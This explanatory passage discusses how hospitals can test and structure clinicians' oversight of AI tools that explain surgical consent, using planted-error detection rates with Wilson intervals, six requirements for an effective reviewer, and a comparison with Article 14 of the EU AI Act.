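Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors in old consent transcripts and a surgeon catches 18. A detection rate of 90% sounds good, but the surgeon may have been lucky. If *p* is the share caught, *n* the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

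If a surgeon catches 18 of 20 errors (*p* = 0.9, *n* = 20), the 95% Wilson interval for the surgeon's true catch rate is 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70% to 97%. A surgeon with a true catch rate of 70% would catch at least 18 errors in about one of every 28 such tests.

A surgeon at the low end of that range, who catches 70% of errors, misses ten times as many as one at the high end, who catches 97%. If the surgeon caught 180 out of 200 errors, the range would narrow to about 85% to 93%. One surgeon is unlikely to review that many, but a hospital could pool the results of ten surgeons to judge its review process as a whole. The pooled range would need to be wider than the formula gives, because each surgeon's results aren't fully independent of each other.

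The choice of errors matters as much as their number. A good set of planted errors for gallbladder surgery would include a wrong complication rate, a reversed instruction about medicines, a missing alternative, an illness that the patient doesn't have, and a failure to tell a singer about the risk of hoarseness. Some transcripts should contain no errors, so that the hospital can count false alarms, and the surgeons shouldn't know how many errors to expect. A test full of errors will probably overstate how well they catch them, since people look harder when they keep finding something. The hospital should use old or invented transcripts, so that no planted error can reach a real patient.

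### What a reviewer needs

Planted errors show whether a review works. A hospital can also check beforehand whether the review has any chance of working.

The reviewer needs to see exactly what the patient was told. A summary isn't enough, as the note that left out the abdominal pain shows. With a RAG tool, the reviewer also needs to see the passages the tool retrieved for each answer.

Competence means knowing the procedure well enough to notice what a message leaves out. A California dentist could lawfully review a message about gallbladder surgery, but would be unlikely to notice that it didn't mention the bile duct.

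The reviewer also needs enough time to read the whole transcript.

Reviewers must be able to stop the process. A surgeon must be able to postpone the operation without having to justify an empty theatre slot, and to have a faulty tool switched off. The doctors who oversaw g-AMIE could only send the message or request a follow-up, and they wanted more options, such as ringing the patient. Vedadi and colleagues also describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, which assigns a general practitioner to every conversation. The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation.

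Contact with the patient matters more in consent than in most other uses of AI. If a patient has already read a wrong answer, correcting it in the medical record doesn't help. Someone has to tell the patient and check that they now understand the correct answer. Contact may also reveal pressure on the patient that a transcript doesn't show. Similarly, Koliou and colleagues don't accept teach-back as proof of capacity or voluntariness when only software has prompted it.

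Finally, the hospital needs a record of corrections that shows what was wrong, who changed it and whether the patient was told. Without one, the hospital can't calculate most of the six measures or find out that its leaflet keeps causing the same mistake.

A review that lacks any of these six is likely to be a formality, at least for some kinds of error. Having all six does not guarantee a good review, since Biro's doctors missed errors even though they could read every word of the drafts and change them.

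### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) contains similar requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 adds duties for organisations that use them, such as hospitals.

| What a reviewer needs | Nearest requirement in the Act |
|---|---|
| Access to what the patient was told | Overseers must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output correctly |
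| Competence | Overseers must understand the system's limits and be aware of automation bias, and the hospital must choose people with suitable competence and training |
| Time | None specifically, though the hospital must give overseers the "necessary support" |
| Power to stop | Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output and to halt the system |
| Contact with the patient | None |
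| A record of corrections | The system must log events automatically, but the Act doesn't specifically require a record of what clinicians corrected |

Whether Article 14 covers a consent tool depends on what the tool does. Explaining an operation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a consent tool is more likely to be covered as a medical device. The Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that calculates Robin's personal risk of complications to help choose a treatment would probably qualify. A chatbot that only explains the hospital's leaflet might not be a medical device, in which case Article 14 wouldn't apply, even though the chatbot's mistakes could be just as harmful.

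Article 14 doesn't yet apply to the tools that qualify. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. The Act will affect hospitals in Berlin, but generally not those in Britain, Singapore or Pennsylvania.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. A surgeon could satisfy the article without speaking to the patient, although German law separately requires that conversation.
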